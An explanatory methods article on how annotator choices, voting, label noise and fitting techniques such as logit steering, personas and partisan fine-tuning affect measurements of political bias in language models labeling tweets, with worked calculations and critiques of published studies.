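The tweet author's party is a useful second reference for the question about equal treatment because it does not depend on the annotators. If the model makes more mistakes on Republicans' tweets when measured against both references, the choice of annotators is unlikely to be the cause.

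Researchers should name the reference in the same sentence as the figure when they publish the result. For example, they could write, "The model's net lean was −0.12 relative to the average label from 400 American adults, half Democrats and half Republicans, who labeled the tweets in 2026 without definitions of left and right." Reporting only that the model "leans left by 0.12" leaves out most of what a reader needs to interpret the figure.

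Researchers should also publish the exact instructions, including what they told annotators about the purpose of the labels. Fleisig and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged either whether an outfit had certain features or whether it broke a dress code banning those features. They were less likely to say that an outfit broke the code than that it had the banned features. Annotators who think their labels will decide which tweets a platform removes might be similarly reluctant to choose Left or Right.

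## Estimate how far disagreement moves the bias figure

A study that reports a net lean of −0.05 might have reported +0.05 with different annotators, a different voting rule or a different way of handling disputed tweets. Researchers can estimate the effect of each choice separately. The numbers in this section are illustrative unless they come from MITweet's published counts or a named study.

### Change the mix of annotators

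Suppose a model's mean label on a set of tweets is −0.10. Left-leaning annotators give the same tweets a mean label of −0.02, and right-leaning annotators give them −0.20. If *w* is the left-leaning share of the panel:

- reference mean = *w* × (−0.02) + (1 − *w*) × (−0.20)
- net lean = −0.10 − reference mean = 0.10 − 0.18 × *w*

| Left-leaning share of the panel | Reference mean | Net lean |
|---:|---:|---:|
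| 0% | −0.20 | +0.10 |
| 30% | −0.15 | +0.05 |
| 50% | −0.11 | +0.01 |
| 56% | −0.10 | 0 |
| 67% | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| 100% | −0.02 | −0.08 |

The net lean changes sign when left-leaning annotators make up 56% of the panel. An evenly split panel would therefore give the opposite sign from a panel like Shen and Rosé's, which had about two left-leaning workers for every right-leaning one.

Chance alone can produce such a difference. If a project recruited 56 annotators, the number MITweet used, from a population split evenly between left and right, it would have a 17% chance of getting at least 32 left-leaning people, which is enough to make the net lean negative. However, in 95% of such draws the net lean would stay between about −0.01 and +0.03.

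The mix of annotators can change the sign of the net lean only if the model's mean label lies between the two groups' means. A model at −0.30 would lean left of any panel drawn from these annotators. The mix also can't move the net lean by more than the gap between the groups' means, which is 0.18 here. If a study publishes each group's mean, readers can calculate the result for any mix.

The gap may be small in practice. Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, had 354 Americans rate news articles for four kinds of bias on a scale from 1 to 6. They wrote three definitions of each kind and gave each participant one. The effect of participants' political orientation was below 0.10 points. If that limit applies to each step of the 0-to-7 political scale, people at opposite ends could still differ by up to 0.7 points.

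Changing the definition of political bias moved people's average ratings by up to 0.19 points, and those of four language models by 0.37 to 0.76. Participants rated how biased an article was but not in which direction, so we can't use the study to estimate how far apart left-leaning and right-leaning annotators would place tweets. But the results suggest that researchers should settle the definitions before they consider the mix of annotators.

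### Take a majority vote

Suppose that 60% of all potential annotators would label a tweet Left and 40% would label it Center. If three of them vote, Left wins when all three choose it or when exactly two do:

- chance that Left wins = 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

The annotators' mean label is −0.60, but over many such tweets the mean of the majority labels is −0.648. A model that chose Left 60% of the time, as the annotators do, would have a net lean of +0.048. If the other 40% of annotators chose Right instead of Center, a model that matched them would have a net lean of +0.096.

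Adding voters makes the majority label more stable but moves it further from the average reading. Left wins 68.3% of five-person votes and about 98% of 99-person votes.

The effect cancels out if as many tweets have a narrow majority for Right as for Left. It might not cancel out on MITweet, because several facets have more labels on one side than the other. Voting probably moves the reference labels further left on Justice Orientation and further right on Personal Right. A model that read tweets as the average annotator did would then appear to lean right on the first facet and left on the second.

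With three voters, though, the effect is limited. If a share *p* of annotators prefers one of two labels, voting raises that label's share by *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1), which is at most 9.6 percentage points. On Military Force, we estimated earlier that two annotators differed on 14.7% of the labels. If the annotators of each tweet were choosing between two neighboring labels, voting could have moved that facet's mean by at most about 0.06 (our calculation). For a choice between Left and Right, the limit would be about 0.12.

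### Put the discarded tweets back

MITweet's researchers discarded 25.9% of the tweets they had annotated because the annotators disagreed too much. The remaining labels have a mean of −0.14. If the discarded tweets could have had any labels at all, the mean for the full sample could lie anywhere in this range (our calculation):

- lowest mean = 0.741 × (−0.139) + 0.259 × (−1) = −0.36
- highest mean = 0.741 × (−0.139) + 0.259 × (+1) = +0.16

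A model with a mean label of −0.10 on the full sample could therefore have a net lean anywhere from −0.26 to +0.26.

The true range is probably much narrower, because each discarded tweet had a facet on which the two or three annotators who considered it Related all chose different labels. Left and Center average −0.5, Center and Right average +0.5, and the other combinations average 0. If we score each disputed facet as the average of its annotators' labels, the full-sample mean must lie between −0.23 and +0.03 (our calculation). The same model's net lean would then be between −0.13 and +0.13.

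Both ranges treat each tweet as a single label, which may make them too narrow. Discarded tweets may also have had labels on undisputed facets, while 945 of the tweets the researchers kept have no political label. If the discarded tweets had two labels each, the first range would widen to between −0.43 and +0.25. The overall mean also combines facets whose definitions of Left have little in common, so these figures are useful only for judging the size of the uncertainty.

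Researchers can avoid the problem by keeping the disputed tweets in the dataset, along with every annotator's answer. They can then calculate the net lean with and without those tweets.

### Allow for random mistakes in the reference

Annotators also make mistakes unrelated to politics. These mistakes limit how well any model can score and can make a perfect model look biased.

Suppose 80 of 100 tweets are truly Left and 20 are truly Right. One annotator labels each tweet correctly 90% of the time, as Center 5% of the time, and as the opposite side 5% of the time. The table shows the expected results.

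| True label | Annotator says Left | Annotator says Center | Annotator says Right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 80 Left tweets | 72 | 4 | 4 |
| 20 Right tweets | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| Total | 73 | 5 | 22 |

A model that labels every tweet correctly matches this annotator only 90% of the time. Its mean label is −0.60 and the annotator's is −0.51, so it appears to lean left by 0.09. Of the 22 tweets that the annotator labeled Right, 4 are truly Left, so the model's Right-to-Left reversal rate is 18%, compared with a Left-to-Right rate of 1.4%. Both rates come entirely from the annotator's mistakes and the shortage of Right tweets, though they would normally be strong evidence of a left lean. Error rates for each class are independent of the mix of classes only when the reference labels are correct.

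If three such annotators made their mistakes independently, and the researcher discarded tweets on which all three differed, majority voting would shrink the perfect model's apparent lean to about 0.01 and its Right-to-Left reversal rate to about 3%. Voting reduces random mistakes, but it also hides real differences in how people read a tweet. A researcher who has the separate labels can calculate the net lean with and without voting.

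Noise in the labels also makes good models hard to rank. A model that is right 90% of the time would match the single annotator on only about 81.5% of the tweets, if its mistakes were independent of the annotator's. A model that made the same mistakes as the annotator could match on more than 90%, and so score higher than a perfect model.

Agreement among annotators is one way to judge whether noise in their labels explains a model's errors. For *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (Banik, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), three researchers labeled headlines and Facebook posts about the Israel–Palestine conflict as unbiased, biased against Israel, biased against Palestine or one of four other categories. Their agreement, measured as kappa, was between 0.65 and 0.68 before they resolved their differences through discussion. GPT-5's agreement with the final labels was 0.34. Random mistakes by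 the annotators are unlikely to explain such a large gap, because they would also have lowered the annotators' agreement with one another.

The comparison is slightly unfair to GPT-5 because the annotators had detailed guidelines and the model had none in this test. Banik and colleagues also gave definitions to RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model, which labeled 57% of posts unbiased, compared with 41% for the annotators. RoBERTa missed bias in more than half of the posts that the annotators considered biased against Palestine and in 42% of those they considered biased against Israel.

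Banik and colleagues attribute the differences to the models, which often reacted to loaded words such as "terrorist" or "occupation", while people considered who was speaking and how the post framed the events. RoBERTa also treated quotations as the author's own opinion. Adding more annotators would not remove such errors.

### Let experts and models label the same articles

Who assigns the labels can also change what researchers conclude about the texts. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) tested this on 9,830 American news articles that experts at AllSides, a company that rates media bias, had labeled Left, Center or Right. Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o mini and a version of GPT-4o mini with extra training on 2,000 labeled examples labeled the same articles.

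Llama also measured how positive each article's tone was toward various topics. The study then estimated how much a one-standard-deviation increase in positive tone moved the ideology label, with Left as 0, Center as 1 and Right as 2. Every comparison used the same tone measurements, so only the source of the ideology labels changed. The table shows some of the results, with an asterisk where the 95% interval excludes zero.

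| Topic | Experts | GPT-4o mini, extra training | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Donald Trump | +0.043* | +0.045* | +0.086* | +0.106* |
| Republican Party | +0.037* | +0.028* | +0.046* | +0.050* |
| Hillary Clinton | −0.044* | −0.048* | −0.060* | −0.063* |
| Joe Biden | −0.014 | −0.022* | −0.024* | −0.029* |
| Defense and security | −0.001 | −0.008 | +0.015 | +0.025* |

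A researcher using Llama's labels instead of the experts' would estimate that a positive tone toward Trump has two and a half times as large an effect on an article's perceived ideology. They would also find an effect for defense that does not appear with the experts' labels.

According to the paper, the two models without extra training inflate effects two- to threefold, but this is true only for Trump. On the other five topics with a significant effect under all four sets of labels, their estimates were 1.1 to 1.5 times the experts' (our calculation), and the intervals overlap. The intervals also overlap for Biden, so the lack of a significant effect under the experts' labels is not good evidence that the experts responded differently. Llama's figures have a further weakness because Llama measured tone as well as ideology. If it misread an article as friendly to Trump, it could have made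 the same mistake in both tasks and strengthened the apparent effect.

The results for groups of related topics are less certain than those for individual topics because two versions of the paper contradict each other. The abstract in the July 2026 conference proceedings reports significant effects only with labels from the model that had extra training, not with the experts' labels. The other version reports a significant effect for public health with all four sets of labels. It also presents extra training as bringing the model closer to the experts, whereas the proceedings abstract attributes a false association between tone and ideology to that training.

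### Few studies compare a model with each political group

Few studies calculate a model's political lean separately against left-leaning and right-leaning annotators. The closest example is *Hope vs. Hate* by Pofcher, Homan and colleagues (2025), which used 3,750 YouTube comments on news videos about LGBTQ+ issues. A Democrat, a Republican and an independent each labeled every comment as positive toward the LGBTQ+ community, negative, neutral or irrelevant. The researchers then measured how often three models chose the same label as each group.

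| Model | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o mini | 59.6% | 55.2% | 58.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 51.4% | 48.1% | 50.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 53.5% | 49.5% | 52.6% |

All three models agreed least with Republicans, and Pofcher and colleagues conclude that the models align more with liberal raters. But independents also agreed more with Democrats (kappa 0.477) than with Republicans (0.396), a gap of 0.08. We roughly estimate that GPT-4o mini's 4.4-point gap in accuracy corresponds to a kappa gap of about 0.06, assuming the model used the four labels about as often as the annotators did. By this measure, the model's tilt toward Democrats' labels was no larger than that of independents.

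The study measured agreement, not the direction of disagreement, so we can't tell whether the models judged comments to be more positive or more negative than Republicans did. Its majority labels also leave out the 11.3% of comments on which all three annotators differed. Each annotator's label and party are available, so another researcher could code negative as −1, neutral as 0 and positive as +1, and calculate the difference in means for each party. The irrelevant comments would need separate treatment, as "Unrelated" tweets do in MITweet.

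Other characteristics of annotators seem to matter less than the difficulty of the text. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) compared three models' judgments of toxicity, offensiveness and politeness with those of annotators of different genders, races and levels of education. Disagreement among the annotators predicted the models' agreement with them far better than any of these characteristics did. Part of this effect is unavoidable, since a single label can't match annotators who chose different ones.

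The group whose labels the models matched more closely also varied by dataset. The models' labels were closer to those of white annotators on offensiveness and politeness, but closer to those of non-white annotators on one set of toxicity labels. Brown and colleagues did not examine politics, but their results are a reason to run any comparison of political groups on more than one dataset before attributing a difference to the model.

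### Resample the annotators as well as the tweets

Researchers often calculate a margin of error by resampling. They draw a new set of tweets at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculate the net lean. They do this several thousand times and take the range covering the middle 95% of the results as the margin of error.

Resampling only the tweets measures how much the net lean depends on which tweets the researchers collected, but not how much it depends on which annotators they recruited. If one annotator consistently labels tweets further left than the others do, that tendency will not average out over another thousand tweets.

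Suppose that 56 annotators have personal leans with a standard deviation of 0.15, and that each labels an equal share of 12,594 tweets. Suppose also that the model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.6. The two sources of uncertainty are:

- from the tweets: 0.6 ÷ √12,594 = 0.005
- from the annotators: 0.15 ÷ √56 = 0.020

If the researchers resampled only the tweets, a net lean of −0.03 would have a margin of about ±0.01 and would look clearly different from zero. If they also resampled the annotators, the margin would be about ±0.04, and the model might not lean left at all.

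To account for variation among annotators, the researchers should also draw annotators at random with repeats in each round and use only their labels, counting each person's labels once for every time they are drawn. If the panel is politically balanced by design, the researchers should draw separately from each side to keep the mix the same. Drawing annotators this way requires an anonymous ID for each one, which MITweet's release lacks.

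### Compare the model with a held-out annotator

A net lean of −0.10 is easier to interpret if we know how far individual annotators differ from the rest of the panel. Suppose four annotators label the same tweets and the model's mean label is −0.25. We can leave out one annotator at a time and compare both that person and the model with the other three.

| Annotator left out | Annotator's mean label | Annotator's net lean against the other three | Model's net lean against the same three |
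|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | −0.30 | −0.20 | −0.15 |
| B | −0.16 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| C | −0.10 | +0.07 | −0.08 |
| D | −0.04 | +0.15 | −0.06 |

The model's net lean measured against all four annotators is −0.10, but annotator A leans further left than the model. A researcher who would accept A's labels has little reason to reject the model's for leaning too far left. The range is only a rough guide with four annotators, though, and A might have misunderstood the task.

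Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this kind of comparison into a statistical test of whether a model can replace an annotator. The test measures agreement instead of lean:

1. Leave out one annotator. For each text, check whether the model or that person agrees with more of the remaining annotators. A tie counts for both.
2. Calculate how often the model did at least as well as the person, and how often the person did at least as well as the model.
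3. Test whether the model's share is higher after subtracting an allowance from the person's share, because human labels cost more. The suggested allowance is 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
4. Repeat this for every annotator and correct for the number of tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

For example, suppose three annotators label a tweet Left, Left and Center, and the model labels it Left. When the annotator who chose Center is left out, the model agrees with both remaining annotators and the omitted annotator agrees with neither. When either of the others is left out, the model and the omitted annotator each agree with one of the remaining two, so they tie.

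The test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 texts. At least one model passed on nine of the ten datasets that Calderon and colleagues tried. They also proved that a model giving the majority label every time would get the best possible score. Passing therefore does not show that a model is politically neutral. If most annotators lean left and this affects their labels, a model scores better by reading tweets as they do.

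The original test is difficult to use when different people label different tweets, as in MITweet. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, developed a version for this situation. It repeatedly draws a sample of texts with three human labels each, replaces one of the three with the model's label, and checks how much Krippendorff's alpha changes. The model passes if, in at least 95% of the samples, the following is above zero:

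- alpha with the model − alpha without it + 0.1 × (1 − alpha without it)

The last term allows a small loss of agreement. For example, if the annotators' alpha is 0.80, the model may lower it by up to 0.02. The test needs each annotator's separate answer, though not annotator IDs, so nobody can run it on MITweet's public data. Because it ignores who gave each label, it also can't show whether a few prolific annotators moved the result.

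Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with a standard prompt. The results for separate groups of annotators are more relevant to political bias. Omar and colleagues found that four models passed on a set of conversations rated for safety when all the annotators were pooled. Only one of the four passed in every group when they tested 13 demographic groups separately, and the other three failed among Latino annotators. Testing Democrats and Republicans separately would require at least three annotators from each party for every tweet.

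In simulations, a model that answered at random could pass the test when the annotators' alpha was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Alpha also does not measure the direction of errors, so a model that made about as many errors as a typical annotator could pass even if all its errors were leftward. The test should therefore supplement the net lean rather than replace it.

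### Use the full spread of labels

A single label can hide disagreement among a tweet's readers. In one dataset used in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025), four people rated how close in meaning two questions about aliens were, on a scale from −5 to 5. Their ratings were −3, −1, 4 and 5. There is no majority, and the mean, 1.25, is more than two points from every rating.

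Leonardelli and colleagues organized a competition to predict such disagreements. The entrants' systems predicted what share of annotators would choose each label in one task, and each person's answer in the other. None of the four datasets was about political ideology, but the scoring methods would work for tweets.

For ordered labels, the organizers used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one distribution we would have to move, and how far, to turn it into another. Suppose that 50% of readers label a tweet Left, 40% Center and 10% Right. The table compares three possible sets of answers from a model that labels the tweet many times.

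| Model's answers (Left / Center / Right) | Wasserstein distance | Net lean |
|---|---:|---:|
| 60% / 30% / 10% | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| 40% / 40% / 20% | 0.20 | +0.20 |
| 40% / 60% / 0% | 0.20 | 0 |

In the first two rows, the model's answers differ from the readers' in one direction only, so the distance equals the size of the net lean. In the last row, the model moves some answers from Left to Center and others from Right to Center. The net lean is zero, but the distance is not, because the model's answers still differ from the readers'. Reporting both figures reveals errors that cancel out within a tweet.

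This comparison needs more than three labels per tweet, because three labels can't show a 50/40/10 split. A researcher could collect ten new labels for each of 300 MITweet tweets on one facet, five from left-leaning annotators and five from right-leaning ones. Those 3,000 judgments would be enough to calculate the net lean for each group, run the replacement test within each group and compare the full spread of labels. If errors varied as much as in the earlier example, the choice of tweets alone would give the net lean a margin of about ±0.07, so this sample could detect a large lean but not a small one.

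## Adjust a model to its annotators and judge what the gain shows

A researcher can train a correction that brings a model's labels closer to the annotators' labels, producing annotator-aligned labels. Xia and colleagues did this on MITweet and raised the accuracy of two models by about 20 percentage points, but a program that did not use the tweets' text could have achieved most of that gain.

### How logit steering changes a label

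A model chooses the label with the highest raw score, called a logit. Xia and colleagues leave the model itself unchanged and adjust only its scores for Left, Center and Right, so they call the method logit steering. For each tweet, they take the model's hidden state *h*, the long list of numbers that the model computes from the text, and calculate two quantities from it:

- direction: *s* = v_s · *h* + b_s
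- size: *g* = softplus(v_g · *h* + b_g)

Here v_s and v_g are lists of weights, with one weight for each number in the hidden state, and b_s and b_g are constants. Softplus is a function that turns any number into a positive one, so *g* cannot be negative. The method then updates the three scores:

- new Left score = L − *s* − *g*/2
- new Center score = C + μ*g*
- new Right score = R + μ*s* − *g*/2

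The number μ, between 0 and 1, limits how much the method adds to one label when it subtracts from another. Training sets the weights, the constants and μ to make the annotators' labels as probable as possible.

Suppose a model scores a tweet 2.0 for Left, 0.5 for Center and 1.0 for Right, with *s* = 0.8, *g* = 0.3 and μ = 0.5.

| | Left | Center | Right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original score | 2.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
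| Change due to *s* | −0.80 | 0 | +0.40 |
| Change due to *g* | −0.15 | +0.15 | −0.15 |
| New score | 1.05 | 0.65 | 1.25 |
| Original probability | 63% | 14% | 23% |
| New probability | 35% | 23% | 42% |

The direction term alone changes the label from Left to Right, because *g* lowers Left and Right by the same amount and so could only change the label to Center.

The two terms seem to work roughly as Xia and colleagues intended. The direction term was largest when a model had labeled a Right tweet Left. The size term averaged about 0.32 when a model had labeled a Center tweet Left and was close to zero when it had labeled a Left or Right tweet Center.

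### What training on a fifth of the labels achieved

Xia and colleagues trained the correction on 20% of the labels for each facet. The table compares the results with two simpler baselines. The first gives every tweet its facet's most common label, such as Left on Justice Orientation and Right on Personal Right. The second is Liu and colleagues' most accurate classifier, a version of BERTweet trained on 70% of the tweets.

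| Method | Accuracy (%) | Macro-F1 (%) | Gain over zero-shot prompt (accuracy / macro-F1) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Most common label on each facet (our calculation) | 62.4 | 25.2 | – |
| BERTweet | 65.9 | 42.7 | – |
| Qwen2.5 7B with steering | 65.9 | 48.4 | +21.0 / +11.8 |
| Llama 3 8B with steering | 66.8 | 50.8 | +19.9 / +13.4 |

Both steered models are at least as accurate as BERTweet and have a higher macro-F1, using less than a third as much training data. If the results hold on new tweets, steering can make a small model follow MITweet's conventions with relatively little training data.

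A program that always gives the most common label achieves about four-fifths of the accuracy gain from steering. It beats the unadjusted Qwen by 17 points and the unadjusted Llama by 15, and steering adds only 3.5 points for Qwen and 4.5 for Llama beyond that. If Xia and colleagues tested on 15% of the data, as Liu and colleagues did, some facets would have only 10 to 20 test tweets, so the margin of error would be about four points by our calculation. If the published accuracy pools all the labels instead of averaging over facets, the program does better than both steered models, at 72.2%.

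Logit steering can easily learn the label mix. If all the weights were zero, *s* and *g* would be the same for every tweet on a facet, and a large enough constant would make the model give that facet's most common label every time. Xia and colleagues found that the direction term pushed away from Left even on tweets the model had correctly labeled Left, which suggests that part of the correction works this way.

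Learning the label mix cannot explain the macro-F1, though. A program that ignores the tweets has an expected macro-F1 of at most 33.3% on any facet, reached by guessing each label as often as the annotators used it (our calculation). Both steered models averaged well above that, so the correction must have used information in the tweets or been tested on tweets used to develop it.

With steering, Llama scored only slightly above random guessing on the two facets where it had done worst without it. Its macro-F1 rose from 0.073 to 0.373 on Personal Right and from 0.14 to 0.42 on Military Force. Guessing labels at random in the annotators' proportions would have given 0.333 on both, so most of these gains could come from matching those proportions.

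The scores for individual facets also look odd. Xia and colleagues list gains of 0.30, 0.28, 0.20, 0.18 and 0.11 for five facets. All are whole hundredths, although three of the starting scores have four decimals, such as 0.3439. The probability of this happening by chance on those three facets is about one in a million. The table may contain rounded gains added to exact starting scores, so the facet results are approximate at best.

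### Whether the test included the training tweets

The correction has 8,195 parameters in Llama 3 8B, because each list of weights is as long as the model's hidden state, which has 4,096 entries. Xia and colleagues nevertheless describe the trained parameters as a handful of numbers. A fifth of the labels is only about 700 on Personal Right and 14 on Church-State Relations. If Xia and colleagues trained a separate correction for each facet, as their description suggests, each correction could memorize all of its training labels.

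Researchers normally test such a method only on tweets it was not trained on. The paper does not describe a separate test set and presents the results as performance "on the full MITweet benchmark". If the test included the training tweets, and the correction had memorized them, accuracy on the remaining tweets would be 58.5% for Llama and 57.4% for Qwen. Both are below the accuracy of always choosing the most common label. A program that memorized a fifth of the labels and guessed the rest at random, in the same proportions as the annotators' labels, would have a macro-F1 of 46.7%, close to the published scores (all our calculations).

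Xia and colleagues may well have kept the tweets separate without saying so in the paper. Publishing the split would show whether they did. They could also train the constants alone, with all the weights set to zero, and test that version on the same tweets. The difference in results between the two versions would show how much the correction learned from the text.

### The method learned a consensus

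MITweet releases only merged labels, so the "annotator-specific" correction learned the consensus of the dataset's 56 annotators. The experiments do not test whether it can learn how an individual annotator differs from the others.

One annotator's labels might be too few for the method. If the annotators shared the work equally, each would have supplied the finished dataset with about 190 labels on Personal Right, six on Political Regime and four on Church-State Relations (our calculation). To adjust a model to one annotator, Xia and colleagues would have had to train on far fewer labels than they did, or share information between facets or annotators.

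Xia and colleagues present the change from Left to Right for the statement about military action as an example correction, but it does not match the consensus, because MITweet defines militarism as Left. A general push away from Left would produce this change, whereas a method that had learned the difference between militarism and pacifism would have kept the Left label here and changed the labels of pacifist tweets. A change from Left to Right should not count as a correction until someone has checked it against the reference label.

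### Give the model a political persona

A researcher can also try to make a model imitate an annotator without training it, by telling it to answer as a person with particular views. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, tested how this affects judgments of hate speech. They gave six open models 200,000 invented descriptions of people, or personas, and had the models take the Political Compass Test as each one. For each model, they kept 400 personas with extreme scores and had the model label texts and memes in those roles.

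Giving Llama 3.1 70B a persona hardly changed its average accuracy on 10,000 general texts, which went from 78.0% to 78.3%. But its authoritarian-right personas labeled 31.5% of the texts as hate speech, compared with 36.7% for its libertarian-left personas.

The differences were larger on 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups. The reference labels marked all of these posts as hateful, and the table shows the percentage that Llama 3.1 70B also classified as hateful.

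| Group attacked | Left-wing personas | Right-wing personas |
|---|---:|---:|
| Liberals | 69.6 | 51.0 |
| Left-wingers | 61.2 | 41.4 |
| Right-wingers | 63.1 | 75.9 |
| Republicans | 55.5 | 68.0 |

Personas from each side were better at recognizing attacks on their own side. Qwen2.5 32B behaved similarly, but in the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, left-wing personas flagged more posts whichever group was attacked. The test contained no harmless political posts, so it could not measure whether any persona also flagged those.

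These results show that a persona can change the direction of a model's errors without changing its accuracy, but not that the persona labels texts as real people with those politics would. In Hettiachchi and colleagues' study of misogynistic tweets, right-leaning workers labeled more tweets as hate speech than left-leaning workers did, whereas Civelli and colleagues' right-wing personas usually flagged fewer texts than their left-wing ones. The two studies used different texts, so they do not directly conflict. A researcher who wants to imitate conservative annotators still needs labels from real conservatives to check the persona against.

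### Fine-tune a model on one side's writing

Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it on more examples. In *PoliTune* (2024), Agiza, Mostagir and Reda used it to push Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to the left or the right. They collected right-wing posts from Truth Social and left-wing posts from Reddit. A larger model, Llama 3 70B, removed irrelevant posts and then wrote a question to go with each remaining one. This gave about 9,000 right-wing and 11,000 left-wing examples.

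Agiza and colleagues also made smaller datasets, with 2,800 right-wing and 2,300 left-wing examples, in which the larger model wrote two opposing answers to each question. Training on these pairs rewarded the model for preferring the answer with the intended politics. To save computing power, they froze the original weights and trained a small set of additional ones.

During training, GPT-4 scored the models' answers to a few political questions from 0 (left) to 20 (right), and the models repeatedly took the Political Compass Test. Both measures moved in the intended direction. Training on raw posts without questions was much less effective.

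A few thousand examples were therefore enough to change the opinions these models expressed. Agiza and colleagues did not test how the models labeled other people's texts.

A test of assimilation and contrast requires models with varied politics, which fine-tuning could produce. A researcher could fine-tune a left-wing and a right-wing version of the same model and have both label MITweet's Center tweets. Because the two versions would have the same architecture and original training, a consistent difference between their labels would probably come from the political fine-tuning.

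### Predict each annotator separately

Some models learn from separate annotators' labels instead of merging them first. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, review more than 110 papers on annotator disagreement and sort the models into three families:

| Family | How it treats annotators | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden truth | Assumes one correct label per text and estimates how reliable each annotator is | Usually one label per text |
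| Separate outputs | Processes the text once, then uses a separate final layer for each annotator | Each annotator's label |
| Annotator embeddings | Represents each annotator as a list of numbers and combines it with the text | Each annotator's label, even with thousands of annotators |

The first family suits tasks with a correct answer. If left-leaning and right-leaning readers interpret a tweet differently, these methods would treat one side's reading as error. The other two families are closer to what Xia and colleagues set out to do. In jury learning, an embedding method, the researcher chooses the members of an imaginary jury and the model predicts each member's vote. The researcher could then compare the predicted verdicts of a mostly Democratic jury and an evenly split one.

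Xu and Jurgens find that the most successful models learn partly from each annotator and partly from the whole group. For MITweet, such a model could learn the schema from everyone's labels and use one person's labels only to learn how that person differs from the group. This would help on the rare facets, where each annotator gave only a few labels.

Knowing an annotator's demographic group does not reliably help a model adjust to that annotator. Xu and Jurgens describe the evidence as mixed and cite work in which models given demographic information seemed to rely more on individual annotators' habits than on anything the group shared. Knowing that an annotator is a Republican may therefore be a poor substitute for having some of that person's labels.

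Annotators who often disagree with others are harder to predict. In tests by Lowmanstone and colleagues, which covered 15 algorithms and 46 datasets, the normalized squared error was 0.025 higher for annotators one standard deviation more prone to disagreement. By our calculation, that is 0.10 on the scale from −1 to +1 used here, or roughly one extra one-step mistake in every ten tweets. The datasets mostly concern subjects such as hate speech, emotion and politeness, so the figure for political labels could be different.

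Predictions were not significantly better for annotators who had supplied more labels. This compares different people, so it does not show whether more labels from the same person would help. But it suggests that collecting more labels may not be enough to make a model work for annotators with unusual views.

### Steer along a partisan direction

Researchers can also change the model's hidden state while it processes a text. To find out what to change, Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress from 2016 to 2023. When asked directly for the author's party, Llama 3.1 8B was right 64.4% of the time. Tam then trained a simple classifier on the hidden state at each of the model's 32 successive processing stages, or layers. The classifier at layer 18 gave a direction that tended to separate Republican tweets from Democratic ones. In a random pair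 with one tweet from each party, the Republican tweet lies further toward the Republican side 94.5% of the time.

That percentage is not comparable with the 64.4%. We estimate that the classifier would guess the party of a single tweet correctly 83% to 87% of the time, assuming equal numbers of tweets from each party and bell-shaped distributions of scores. This is much better than the model's own answers, and it supports Xia and colleagues' view that a model can contain political information that its label does not reflect. However, Tam does not mention keeping each politician's tweets together when dividing the data for testing, so the classifier may have learned to recognize some politicians' styles as well as their parties.

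Tam then pushed the hidden state along this direction while the model completed 150 prompts. When steered left, the model completed "Medicare for All would" with a description of coverage for every American. When steered right, it produced text describing the policy as a nightmare for taxpayers, with a made-up quotation from a Republican congressman. The effect was uneven, since steering right on the repeal of Obamacare produced a list of medical associations that opposed repeal. Removing the partisan direction made a description of Bernie Sanders neutral, but the model then produced text describing Medicare for All as a step back for patient care.

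Tam did not use steering to label tweets. Steering would probably change the labels, but it would be hard to tell why. The steering direction comes from differences between Republican and Democratic tweets, so pushing a tweet's hidden state to the right may cause the later layers to process the tweet as more Republican. The model would then label it further right without imitating how a right-wing reader would judge it.

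A single partisan direction also fits MITweet poorly because the facets define Left and Right differently. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, found a similar problem with a single left-right axis. In Llama 3 8B, statements favoring free markets, which they classed as right-wing, overlapped with statements favoring civil liberty, which they classed as left-wing, so they learned separate directions for economic, diplomatic, civil and social questions.

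Separate directions would help on MITweet only if they followed its definitions. Hu and colleagues put liberty on the left and authority on the right, whereas MITweet puts individual rights on the right. On Personal Right, steering toward their version of the right could move many of the model's labels away from MITweet's.

### Fitting a model to a panel hides its bias against that panel

Fitting a model to a panel of annotators reduces its measured bias relative to that panel, whatever the panel's politics. For example, the earlier model with a mean label of −0.10 could take on the mean label of either the left-leaning or the right-leaning annotators, depending on which group it was fitted to.

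| Model | Mean label | Net lean against left-leaning annotators | Net lean against right-leaning annotators |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before fitting | −0.10 | −0.08 | +0.10 |
| Fitted to left-leaning annotators | −0.02 | 0 | +0.18 |
| Fitted to right-leaning annotators | −0.20 | −0.18 | 0 |

The two fitted models now differ by 0.18, and each is further from the other's panel than the original model was. Two researchers could still each claim to have removed the bias, because each model has a net lean of zero against its own panel.

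A program can even remove a lean without reading the tweets. On MITweet as a whole, always answering Left gives a net lean of −0.86. Always giving each facet's most common label reduces this to −0.14, and guessing at random in proportion to each facet's label frequencies brings it to zero on average (our calculations). The last two programs use only how often the annotators chose each label for each facet.

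Testing on new tweets does not solve the problem if the same panel labels them. The test can show that the model has learned the panel's labeling habits well enough to apply them to new tweets, but those habits may reflect a political lean or an unusual definition, such as MITweet's definition of Military Force.

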